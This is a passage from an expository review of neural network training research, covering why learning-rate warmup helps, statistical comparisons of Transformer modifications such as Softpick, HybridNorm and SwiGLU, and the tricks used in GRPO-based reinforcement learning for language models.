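Kalra and Barkeshli argue that the overwhelming benefit of warmup is that it lets a network tolerate a higher peak learning rate. In the parabola, any rate above 2/h diverges because the curvature h is fixed. In a network, h can change in response to the divergence. They describe this with a model from Damian and others:

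x_new = (1 − lr × h) × x

h_new = h + lr × (a − c × x²)

x is the distance from the valley floor along the steepest direction, a is the curvature's natural drift, and c sets how strongly a large x lowers the curvature. This example uses a = 0, c = 20 and h = 10, and starts at x = 0.1. The learning rate is 0.25, at which gradient descent diverged on the fixed parabola.

| Step | Size of x | Curvature h | Limit 2/h |
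|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 9.1 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 6.4 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 0.49 |

The error grows almost sixfold and then collapses, and the run reaches a flatter region where a learning rate of 0.49 would be safe. Researchers call this a catapult. If the learning rate starts too far above the limit, the loss diverges before the curvature can fall. Warmup raises the rate gradually, so the catapults stay small. In some networks the curvature also falls early in training without a catapult, and a slow warmup gives it time to do so.

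Kalra and Barkeshli varied the peak rate and the length of warmup separately, on image networks and small Transformers. With SGD, longer warmups allowed higher peak rates before training diverged. At peak rates a little below the point of divergence, accuracy depended mostly on the peak rate and hardly on warmup length. Some networks whose starting weights lay in a flat region of the loss reached their best accuracy with no warmup.

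With Adam, the relevant curvature is the curvature after Adam rescales each weight's steps. In one fully connected network, it started at about a million, far above the limit of about 38,000 for a learning rate of 0.001. It starts so high because Adam divides by the size of the first gradient, which is almost zero for some weights. This happened even when every gradient was computed on the full dataset, which again counts against sampling noise as the cause. A catapult also disrupts training for longer with Adam, because the large gradients stay in its running average and keep later steps small.

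If warmup only helps once the learning rate reaches the limit, the steps before that point are wasted. Kalra and Barkeshli therefore estimated the limit at the start of training, which took about ten evaluations of the loss, and began the ramp there. This saved nearly all of the warmup steps when the peak rate was below the limit, and up to half when it was above, though fewer when the peak was near the point of divergence. The method doesn't work for their SGD-trained Transformers, because those showed no catapult at the start.

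They also proposed GI-Adam, which starts the average of squared gradients at the first squared gradient instead of zero. It trained at higher learning rates than Adam and did at least as well as RAdam. But they point out that it can be viewed as ordinary Adam with the learning rate multiplied by √(1 − β2^t). With β2 = 0.999, this factor is 3% at the first step, 31% at step 100 and 80% at step 1,000. Like RAdam, GI-Adam includes a warmup, so its success can't show that fixing the curvature makes warmup unnecessary.

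The GPT-2 results also don't fit the claim that warmup's other benefits are marginal. Kosson and colleagues compared stable runs at the same peak learning rate, and the run with warmup still performed better. Adam's memory of early spikes could explain this for AdamW, but they got the same result with a variant of Lion, which has no such memory.

### Steps that change the network too much

Warmup can only act by shrinking early steps, so Kosson and colleagues asked in what sense those steps are too large. They controlled one measure of step size after another and checked how much warmup still helped.

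The simplest measure is the length of the step. Adam's bias correction for momentum assumes a constant gradient. If the gradients are instead random, the correction lengthens step t, relative to later steps, by a factor of

√((1 + β1^t) / (1 − β1^t))

With β1 = 0.9, this is 4.4 at the first step and 1.4 at the tenth. Their variant of Lion avoids this spike by giving every step the length set by the learning rate. Warmup's advantage shrank but remained significant.

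Next they controlled the angle by which each neuron's weight vector turns. Early in training, weight vectors can be short compared with the length at which growth and decay balance, so a step of a given length turns them further. Their optimizer, LionAR, fixes this angle for a given learning rate. On GPT-2, this made training more stable and narrowed the gap further, but did not close it.

The last measure is how much a step changes each neuron's output. At the start of training, the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, presumably because an untrained model makes similar mistakes on all of them. A step along their average then changes the output for all the examples at once. According to Kosson and colleagues' formula, in a wide layer with a batch of 480, a step of a given length changes the outputs up to √480 (about 22) times as much when all the gradients point the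 same way as when they are unrelated. This would also explain why people find warmup most useful with large batches.

When they shrank each step according to the measured agreement, warmup brought no further benefit, although the final loss was slightly worse than in the best runs. This scaling is an automatic warmup, so the result supports the explanation, but the step size still ramps up. In another version, they kept LionAR, raised the momentum to 0.98 and made two smaller adjustments, and the runs without warmup did best. One of these adjustments still cuts the first step to about 38% of its later length and takes about 50 steps to wear off, though they attribute most of the improvement to the higher momentum.

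In two small Llama-type models, with 124 and 209 million weights, LionAR alone made warmup unnecessary, with no adjustment for early steps. Kosson and colleagues don't know why these models needed less help than GPT-2, but suspect that the models' early gradients agree less. They still recommend a short warmup in practice. Losses in their AdamW baseline varied by about 0.05 between seeds, and they did not repeat every configuration. They report that the ranking of the runs stayed the same, but small gaps between methods are not very reliable.

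They also looked for the lasting damage in a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Multiplying the learning rate by 128 for the first five epochs (passes through the data) cut the final accuracy from 92.1% to 88.2%, and training for about four times as long did not restore it. The network uses ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is negative for every image, it gets no gradient and stays dead, and the large early steps left many units in this state. Freezing the biases during those five epochs restored the accuracy to 92.3%. Kalra and Barkeshli saw something similar in failed Adam runs, where whole layers often output zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, so dead units are only a suggestive explanation for the gap there.

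### Curvature that falls with the loss

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a reason why the curvature is high at the start. They propose that early in training it obeys a bound:

curvature ≤ H0 + H1 × (loss − lowest possible loss)

H0 and H1 are constants that depend on the network and the data. As the loss falls, the bound falls too, and the safe learning rate rises.

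The two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)² / 2 shows the idea and its limits. If a and b are equal and start near zero, the steepest curvature is 1 at the start, 0.5 when ab reaches 0.5, and 2 at the solution. The 2/h limit therefore rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 1, so the learning rate should rise only until ab reaches 0.5. Alimisis and colleagues prove that a network of this kind has these two phases. They observed the same pattern in a language model with 70 million weights, where the first phase covered about 20% of the total fall in the loss.

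They also prove that, under conditions somewhat weaker than convexity, gradient descent with a learning rate that depends on the loss can converge faster than with any fixed rate. A fixed rate must be small enough for the steep start of training, which makes it too small for the rest. The proofs cover gradient descent and SGD but not Adam.

For their experiments they used a simple rule:

lr = peak lr / max(1, loss / C)

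With C = 4, an untrained model with a loss of 10.8, the value when it gives every token equal probability, would start at 37% of the peak learning rate and reach the peak when its loss falls to 4. The tests used Adam or AdamW on language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and on a small Vision Transformer. The rule matched tuned linear warmup in every test, and both beat training without warmup.

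This shows that the loss can be used to time a warmup. It is weaker evidence that curvature is the reason warmup helps, because a linear ramp that ignores the loss did equally well. Kalra and Barkeshli also report that some networks, including standard Transformers, start in flat regions where the curvature tends to rise from the start. The starting weights may explain why the two groups' results differ. Alimisis and colleagues found higher initial curvature when they scaled the starting weights with the network's depth, as many practitioners do.

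### Which explanations are compatible

The two curvature accounts are compatible, since the curvature can fall as the loss falls and then fall further when the learning rate exceeds the limit. The account based on outputs is compatible with both, because a step that changes every output at once is likely to overshoot. But curvature and output change are different quantities, and Kosson and colleagues consider curvature somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the scale of the weights even where a normalization layer cancels the effect of that scale.

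The main disagreement is over Adam. Liu and others thought the problem was that its first denominators were too noisy, while Kalra and Barkeshli think it is that some are too small. The experiments favour Kalra and Barkeshli's explanation. Alimisis and colleagues suggest that most earlier explanations point to secondary benefits of warmup, but this seems premature because their experiments don't test those explanations.

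### How long warmup should last

None of these accounts gives a builder the value of W. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (September 2026), Topollai and Choromanska measured it for Llama-type models in their best 128,000-step runs, with the learning rate held constant after warmup.

| Weights | Peak learning rate | Warmup steps | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
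| 60 million | 0.004 | 30,000 | 23% |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 50,000 | 39% |
| 350 million | 0.004 | 40,000 | 31% |

The handbook's 1–5% is far below this. Much shorter warmups were often enough to prevent failure, but they did not give the lowest loss. The best warmup length grew with run length at high peak learning rates but barely changed at lower ones, where little or no warmup was needed. A team that caps warmup at 1,000 steps and then tunes the learning rate may therefore reject a high rate that would have done well with a longer warmup.

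Topollai and Choromanska explain this with the bowl. Suppose its curvatures are 10 and 1 and the peak rate is 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2. Each step at the peak multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.9, so 59% is left after five steps. If the rate instead climbs evenly from 0.038 to 0.19 over the five steps, it passes close to 0.1, the rate that removes the steep error in one step, and only 1% is left. Warmup slows progress in the shallow direction, where 54% of the error remains instead of 35%.

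Over a long run, warmup is worth the tradeoff only when the learning rate is high enough that the steep direction converges more slowly than the other. In this example, that happens at rates above 2/(10 + 1), or about 0.18. At lower rates, a long run does best without warmup.

A fixed bowl can't fully explain warmup, because the order of the steps makes no difference on it. Small steps at the end would work as well as small steps at the start, and most recipes already end with small steps because they lower the learning rate. Yet when Topollai and Choromanska added such a decay, the ranking of warmup lengths stayed largely the same. They suggest that changing curvature and batch noise make the order matter in real networks.

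Their account does make predictions. They turned the trade-off into a formula for the loss, fitted it to the first 32,000 steps, and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warmups gave a final loss 0.0016 above that of the best warmup tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for a fixed 10% of the run. The formula has five fitted numbers and needs new short runs for each peak rate, so it is partly a description of the data. But it did much better than these two common defaults on training lengths it had not been fitted to.

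### A sound recipe with a wrong reason

Roitman teaches a conventional warmup, with a linear ramp and sensible lengths, and anyone who copies the settings will probably get a working model. But his explanation is wrong. He notes that with β2 = 0.999, Adam's bias correction multiplies the first average of squared gradients by 1,000, and concludes that the effective learning rate is "much smaller than intended".

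He has overlooked that the first average is only 0.001 g². Multiplying it by 1,000 gives back g², so the first step exactly equals the learning rate, as in the earlier example of Adam's update. If the gradients that follow are random, the first step is about 4.4 times as large as a typical later one.

The calculation would be right for an optimizer that started the average at g² and still multiplied it by 1,000. This combination appears to produce GI-Adam's built-in warmup.

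Roitman adds that an unusually large first gradient can dominate the average and make early steps erratic. But a large average makes Adam's steps smaller. If the first gradient is 10 and all later ones are 1, the tenth step is a little under half the learning rate.

Someone who copies the settings would not notice the mistake, but it could mislead someone who reasons from it. If the first steps were too small, the natural remedy would be to raise the early learning rate, but warmup lowers it. The explanation also implies that weakening the bias corrections would restore the intended step size. Kosson and colleagues do recommend removing the momentum correction, but their reason is that it makes early steps too large.

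## Testing many Transformer changes under one setup

Researchers keep proposing changes to the Transformer, and nearly every proposal includes an ablation in which the new version outperforms the baseline. Each ablation uses one codebase and often one or two runs, and the team has usually spent more time tuning the new part than the baseline. The team may also have tried many ideas and published only the one that improved results.

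Testing the changes under one setup removes some of these problems. One group implements many changes in the same codebase, trains every version on the same data with the same settings, and measures how much the results vary between runs. It then compares every change with the same baseline and gives none special treatment.

### More than 40 changes on T5

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google ran the first large comparison of this kind, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They tested more than 40 changes on a model the size of T5-base, which has about 220 million weights. They trained each version on 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding (the SuperGLUE tests), summarization and question answering. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into German. To measure seed noise,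 they ran the first eighth of the main training five times per version.

| Version | Early loss (± standard deviation) | Final loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.182 ± 0.005 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| GeLU in place of ReLU | 2.179 ± 0.003 | 1.838 | 75.8 |
| SwiGLU | 2.127 ± 0.003 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm | 2.167 ± 0.008 | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.135 ± 0.007 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
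| Transparent attention | 2.181 ± 0.014 | 1.874 | 54.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.406 ± 0.036 | 2.053 | 70.1 |

Most changes didn't meaningfully improve the model, and many made it worse. Narang and colleagues sorted the ones that helped into three groups. Some were small, such as SwiGLU, RMSNorm and a change to how the model shares its word embeddings. Others made the model bigger or slower. The Switch Transformer has five times as many weights, though each token uses only a fraction of them, and another change lowered the loss but cut training speed by more than a third. Changes in the third group were first developed in the codebase used for the test.

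That last group is the most revealing, because there is no obvious reason why a good idea should work best in the code where it was developed. Narang and colleagues conjectured that gains depend strongly on implementation details. To check for mistakes of their own, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all said it was correct. They also doubted that their tasks or code were unusual enough to explain the results. They concluded that changes to the Transformer often fail to carry over to other code and uses.

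The loss figures are more trustworthy than the SuperGLUE scores. GeLU ended with the same loss as the baseline but scored four points higher on SuperGLUE. Several changes with slightly worse losses also beat the baseline on SuperGLUE, which suggests that the baseline's score was unluckily low. Narang and colleagues measured seed noise only for the early loss, so we can't tell from their results how large a SuperGLUE gap must be to be meaningful.

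### Measuring the noise

In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with larger models and newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They used a Llama-type model with 1.2 billion weights, trained on 23 billion tokens, and scored each version by its average accuracy on 12 standard tests. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19 changes.

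They trained the baseline three times with different seeds, and it scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. The mean is 0.4829 and the standard deviation is about 0.0021. They then expressed each change's score as a distance from that mean, in standard deviations:

z = (score − 0.4829) / 0.00208

HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers, scored 0.4896, so its z is 3.2. If a change had no effect and the noise followed a bell curve, the probability of a result at least that far from the mean in either direction, called the p-value, would be about 0.14%.

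People often accept a result if its p-value is below 5%, but this makes false positives likely when they test many changes. If all 19 changes were useless, each would still have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests to account for this. HybridNorm's p-value rises from 0.14% to 2.7%, which still passes. QK-Norm, which normalizes the vectors that attention compares, had z = 2.5 and a p-value of 1.2%, which rises to 23% and no longer passes.

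The same problem affects the whole literature. If 19 teams each test one useless change and only those whose change appears to help by chance publish, readers see the successes without any correction for the number of tests.

### Two survivors, then one

Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven were within two. After the correction, two improvements and five deteriorations remained. Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at three billion weights, with the same settings. Training finished for nine of the 12 changes and diverged for the other three.

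| Change | Score at 1.2 billion | z | Corrected p-value | Difference from baseline at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.4922 | +4.5 | 0.00015 | +0.010 |
| HybridNorm | 0.4896 | +3.2 | 0.027 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | 0.4882 | +2.5 | 0.23 | +0.014 |
| ReLU² | 0.4878 | +2.4 | 0.35 | +0.009 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 0.4863 | +1.6 | 1 | +0.017 |
| HyperConnections | 0.4626 | −9.8 | below 0.0001 | diverged |
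| Sigmoid attention | 0.3217 | −77.7 | below 0.0001 | −0.180 |

HybridNorm was one of the two changes that survived at 1.2 billion weights. At three billion, Zhao and colleagues ran it with three seeds, and all three runs diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked. Three failures in such a narrow window are good evidence that the design combined with these settings caused them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures more specifically to HybridNorm normalizing after each feed-forward layer's output is added to the running sum. Earlier work found that activations in such networks grow with depth. That explanation may be right, but they didn't test it. The larger model was also 50% wider, with only four more layers (28 instead of 24), and its gradients looked as stable as the baseline's until just before the runs failed.

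The evidence for the two survivors is also weaker than the corrected p-values suggest, because the formula for z treats the standard deviation as known, although it is estimated from three runs. Softpick is one of two changes that Zhao and colleagues also ran with three seeds. Their test on those runs, which allows for the small sample, gives a p-value of 0.0053, or 0.10 after correction. If one assumes that the noise is equal in all versions and pools the nine runs of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, the corrected p-value is about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.24 for HybridNorm. All three Softpick runs also beat all three baseline runs. Softpick's gain is therefore probably real in this setup, while HybridNorm's was doubtful even before it diverged.

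A change that misses the corrected threshold may still help. If a change truly adds 0.004 to the score, nearly twice the standard deviation, a single run would clear that threshold (z = 3.0) only about 14% of the time. Zhao and colleagues may have missed some real gains at 1.2 billion weights. At three billion, all seven promising changes that finished beat the baseline, including two whose results had been within the noise at the smaller size, and one of those two scored highest. But all seven comparisons used the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven changes look better than they are.

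The noise estimate is also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about data order. They write in their main text that each seed also changed the order of the training data, but in an appendix they write that the order stayed fixed. If the order stayed fixed, their standard deviation leaves out the noise that comes from data order.

### What the surviving change was

Softpick replaces softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted attention to be able to ignore every token, which softmax forbids. For scores x_i, they defined the weights as

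max(e^(x_i) − 1, 0) / Σ |e^(x_j) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues implemented something else under the same name:

max(softmax(x)_i − 1/n, 0)

where n is the number of tokens. With four tokens and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the original formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0. The version in the comparison gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. The two formulas agree on the general idea of cutting small weights to zero, but they disagree about which tokens survive and how strongly.

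The original formula has done worse at this size. Zuhri and colleagues found that it nearly matched softmax in a model with 340 million weights, with a training loss gap of 0.004. At 1.8 billion weights the gap grew to 0.12, and accuracy fell on all four tests. They suspect that many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) get stuck at zero output, or that the attention weights become too small in long texts. So the comparison's best result supports a formula that its authors appear to have written by accident, and provides little evidence about the published one.

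Mismatches can produce failures too. The HyperConnections in the comparison leave out part of the published design because the shared code did not support it. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function applied to each score separately. Its loss on held-out text was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its test score was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason to judge attention changes by tests rather than by loss. They explain that accuracy fell from 0.42 to nearly zero on one test, which requires recalling a word from earlier in a passage, and by 0.03 to 0.08 on each of the other 11. These drops average at most 11 points, so at least 5 of the 16 points remain unexplained.

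Sequence length may explain the gap between loss and test scores. Their formula for sigmoid attention divides by the sequence length, n, so a model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens could compute the wrong attention weights on shorter test questions while still having a good loss on text of the training length. A second change with a similar gap also has n in its formula. This is only a guess, and their version of Softpick did well even though it also contains n.

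### Whether the shared recipe is unfair

The inventor of a failed change can object that the settings suited the baseline and that nobody looked for ones that suited the change. The objection is serious because comparisons of Adam with SGD reversed when researchers tuned more settings, and Dynamic Tanh failed in some SwiGLU models when swapped in without tuning.

Narang and colleagues responded that a truly useful change should work without much retuning. They also argued that if settings were the whole problem, some changes should have happened to work well with the shared settings, but very few did. This second argument is not very strong, because settings that many people have refined around one design may be poor for most alternatives.

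Narang and colleagues also tried tuning one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Only two of the 25 configurations they tested beat the original attempt. The best lowered early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing more than half of the gap to the untuned baseline's 2.182. They chose this design partly because it had many settings to adjust, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the other failures.

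Zhao and colleagues did no tuning for individual changes, arguing that it would bring back the unequal treatment that the shared setup removes. But a group could run the same tuning search for every version, including the baseline. The main obstacle is computing time. Each of their runs at 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on eight chips. Trying three learning rates for 20 versions, with one seed each, would take 60 runs, or 40 days on the same chips.

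HybridNorm is the clearest case where tuning might change the result. All three of its runs failed when the learning rate was near its peak of 0.0003, and a lower peak or a longer warmup might have prevented the failures. Zhao and colleagues accept this and claim only that HybridNorm fails under the shared recipe. LayerScale, which also failed, multiplies each layer's output by trainable numbers that start at 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned too slowly in the time available, but they didn't try other starting values.

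Tests under a shared recipe therefore show what is likely to happen when a builder adds a change to an existing recipe and alters nothing else, as many builders do. They don't show which design is better when each has settings that suit it. Because shared settings mostly put the new designs at a disadvantage, a success is more convincing than a failure. The evidence also covers only two recipes and models of up to three billion weights. HyperConnections and one other change that failed in these tests had shown gains in much larger models, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such changes might become useful at sizes they did not test.

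### SwiGLU, a success without an explanation

SwiGLU was among the clearest successes of 2021, and by 2026 Zhao and colleagues had it in their baseline. It changes the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately between attention layers. The older version multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix:

output = max(xW₁, 0) W₂

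SwiGLU computes two versions of the input and multiplies them together, entry by entry (⊗):

output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one entry of xV is 3. If the matching entry of xW is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the entry of xW is −2, Swish turns it into −0.24 and the product is −0.72. xW thus acts as a gate that controls how much of xV gets through.

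*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU and several similar gated layers. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. He then compared the losses after full training.

| Feed-forward layer | Gated | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 1.677 |
| Swish | no | 1.683 |
| Bilinear (xW ⊗ xV, no curve) | yes | 1.648 |
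| SwiGLU | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU as the curve) | yes | 1.633 |

In shorter runs with four seeds, SwiGLU's loss was 0.053 lower than ReLU's, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005. Swish alone did not improve the loss, while multiplying two linear projections without an activation function gave about 70% of SwiGLU's gain, so most of the benefit comes from the multiplication. Shazeer did not claim to know why, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

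Narang and colleagues found a gain of almost the same size. Their check was not fully independent, because Shazeer was one of those colleagues and had run his own tests in the T5 codebase. But other teams adopted the layer in other codebases. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among its users. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) adds OLMo, and notes that Google's Gemma uses GeGLU, which is nearly identical to SwiGLU. Zhao and colleagues compared the two and found them indistinguishable.

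The layer's popularity doesn't show that a model needs all its features. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* examines one of them, the continued growth of Swish for large positive inputs. Suppressing this growth in small trained models made them perform worse, which shows that they had come to rely on it. A model trained without it from the start might learn to manage, so the experiments also included models trained with a gate that returns to zero for large inputs.

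Two papers from 2026 offer explanations of why gating helps. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue that it makes training examples interfere less with each other. They study a table with a row and a column for every example, in which each entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Gating multiplies the entry for inputs x_i and x_j by roughly

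x_i · x_j / d

where d is the number of entries in each input. For typical random inputs, this factor is about 1 when an example meets itself and close to 0 when two unrelated examples meet.

Suppose the table for two examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its condition number is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the factor for the pair is 0.2, the 0.5 becomes 0.1 and the condition number falls to 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. In the worst case their theory allows, 67% of the first network's loss remains after each step, compared with 18% of the second's.

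The proof covers two-layer networks with ReLU gates and random inputs, when the table hardly changes during training. Lyu and colleagues also trained larger networks, including GPT-2, and found that gated and ungated models with equal training loss had about the same gap between training loss and loss on new data. This fits their view that gating mainly speeds up training.

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, compares the shapes of the functions that ReLU and gated layers can produce. A ReLU layer produces straight pieces joined at corners. A gated layer multiplies two copies of the input, which adds an x² term, so it produces pieces of parabolas, which fit smooth curves better. For functions of one variable, he showed that doubling the number of units can cut a ReLU layer's error to a quarter and a gated layer's to an eighth, and his measurements closely matched both rates.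 On a housing dataset with eight variables, however, the error fell equally slowly for both, and he concedes that the effect may not dominate in large models.

Queiruga used his explanation to predict the effect of a new change, which is the test that matters for a causal explanation. He multiplied in a third copy of the input and expected the error to fall to a sixteenth with each doubling. It fell to about an eleventh, a larger drop than with ordinary gating but smaller than he predicted.

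The shared comparisons provide a further check. Shazeer's bilinear layer beat ReLU even though, with one input variable, it produces a single parabola however many units it has. That result fits Queiruga's account less well than Lyu and colleagues', in which the extra factor comes from the second copy of the input and does not depend on the curve. The results for ReLU², which squares the output of a ReLU, favour Queiruga's account. ReLU² has no gate but produces pieces of parabolas, so on that account it should do about as well as SwiGLU. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which matched the number of weights and used settings chosen around a SwiGLU baseline, it scored slightly higher than SwiGLU at both sizes.

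## Reinforcement learning for language models: removable tricks and random rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, builders often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics, the program only has to compare the model's final answer with a known one. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Interest in it grew quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it in early 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Within a year, researchers had added many tricks to the recipes, and several studies found that builders could remove many of them. One group assigned the scores at random, and a popular model still improved.

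### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most open recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the same question.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one question and two are right. A checker gives the right answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

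advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The eight advantages always add up to zero.

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
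|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to rare events, such as one success on a hard question or one failure on an easy one.

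GRPO also limits how far the updates can go. For every token, it compares the current probability with the probability at the time the model wrote the answer:

ratio = new probability / old probability

contribution = min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the ratio limited to a fixed range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.3. Once the updates have raised it to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2 and the token's gradient vanishes. In a wrong answer, the same happens when the probability has fallen to 0.24, a ratio of 0.8. Every ratio is 1 at the first update after sampling, so clipping only has an effect when the builder makes several updates from one batch of answers.

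GRPO averages the contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers. The original version also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference model, though many later recipes leave this penalty out.

### Contradictory advice about the tricks

Researchers had credited the wrong part of such a method before. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with an older method, TRPO, and traced most of PPO's advantage to details that appeared only in the code or that papers treated as minor. Two of those colleagues, Santurkar and Tsipras, had led the study that refuted the standard explanation of batch normalization.

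By 2025, published advice on reinforcement learning for language models had become contradictory. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the competing recommendations in one codebase. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights, both as base models (trained only to predict text) and after tuning to follow instructions. They trained each model on easy, medium or hard questions.

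| Choice | GRPO's version | Rival version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to compute the mean and standard deviation | Within each group | Across the whole batch (REINFORCE++) | Group mean with batch standard deviation was the most robust |
| Whether to divide by the standard deviation | Yes | No (Dr. GRPO) | Leaving it out helped on easy questions and made little difference on hard ones |
| How to average the loss | Per answer | Per token (DAPO) | Per token was better for base models, per answer for tuned ones |
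| Upper limit on the ratio | 1.2 | 1.28 (DAPO) | The higher limit helped tuned models but not base models |

Differences in setting explain most of the contradictions. On easy questions, a model soon gets nearly everything right, so the rewards hardly vary. If 99% of the answers in a batch are right, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and dividing by it makes every advantage about ten times as large. Liu and colleagues recorded the standard deviation during training and found that it fell quickly on easy data but stayed fairly high on hard data. Their explanation lets a builder decide when to leave the division out, which neither of the original recommendations did.

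Their evidence on averaging is weaker. If a right answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000, averaging per answer gives each token in the wrong answer a tenth of the weight of each token in the right one, so a model can write long wrong answers without much correction. This explains why per-token averaging might help, but not why it stopped helping after tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that tuned models already reason stably and do better when each answer counts as a whole, but this mostly describes the result rather than explaining it.

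Raising the upper limit, known as "clip higher", lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 under the usual limit and 0.0128 under the higher one, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1 under either. With the usual limit, the clip most often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step in an argument, but with the higher limit it mostly affected "is", "the" and commas. Builders usually copy 1.28 from DAPO, but the smaller tuned model kept improving as the limit was raised to 1.32, the highest value tested.

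For base models, Liu and colleagues combined two tricks and called the result Lite PPO. The first subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the batch standard deviation, and the second averages the loss per token. Lite PPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO, which uses at least five tricks. But it keeps the division by the batch standard deviation, which they had found harmful on easy data, so some builders may need to remove part of even this short recipe. The evidence also comes from a single model family and consists mainly of smoothed curves. The bands around the curves show how much accuracy fluctuated over time and don't measure variation between random seeds.

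### A plain recipe that kept up

Four months later, He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, tested how well a recipe would do without most of the tricks. They used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, which DeepSeek had made by training a small Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They kept the settings fixed from start to finish and used a standard set of questions and a simple checker. They mainly compared their recipe with ProRL-V2, which starts from the same model and goes through nine stages with changing settings.

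The plain recipe raised the average score on nine mathematics tests from 37.65% to 54.87%. ProRL-V2 scored 53.08%. The group reports only one run per model, so the 1.8-point difference might be due to the random seed, but the plain recipe did at least roughly as well. It also worked with the same settings on a second model of the same size, scoring 64.32% against 63.81% for a competing method that needed worked solutions from larger models.

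He and colleagues estimate that their recipe used half as much compute as ProRL-V2. They multiplied the number of steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the maximum answer length, which gave about 140 billion tokens for their run and 280 billion for ProRL-V2. For the second figure, they assumed that ProRL-V2 discarded half of the answers it generated because those for the same question were all right or all wrong. If it discarded none, the two runs would have used about the same amount of compute.

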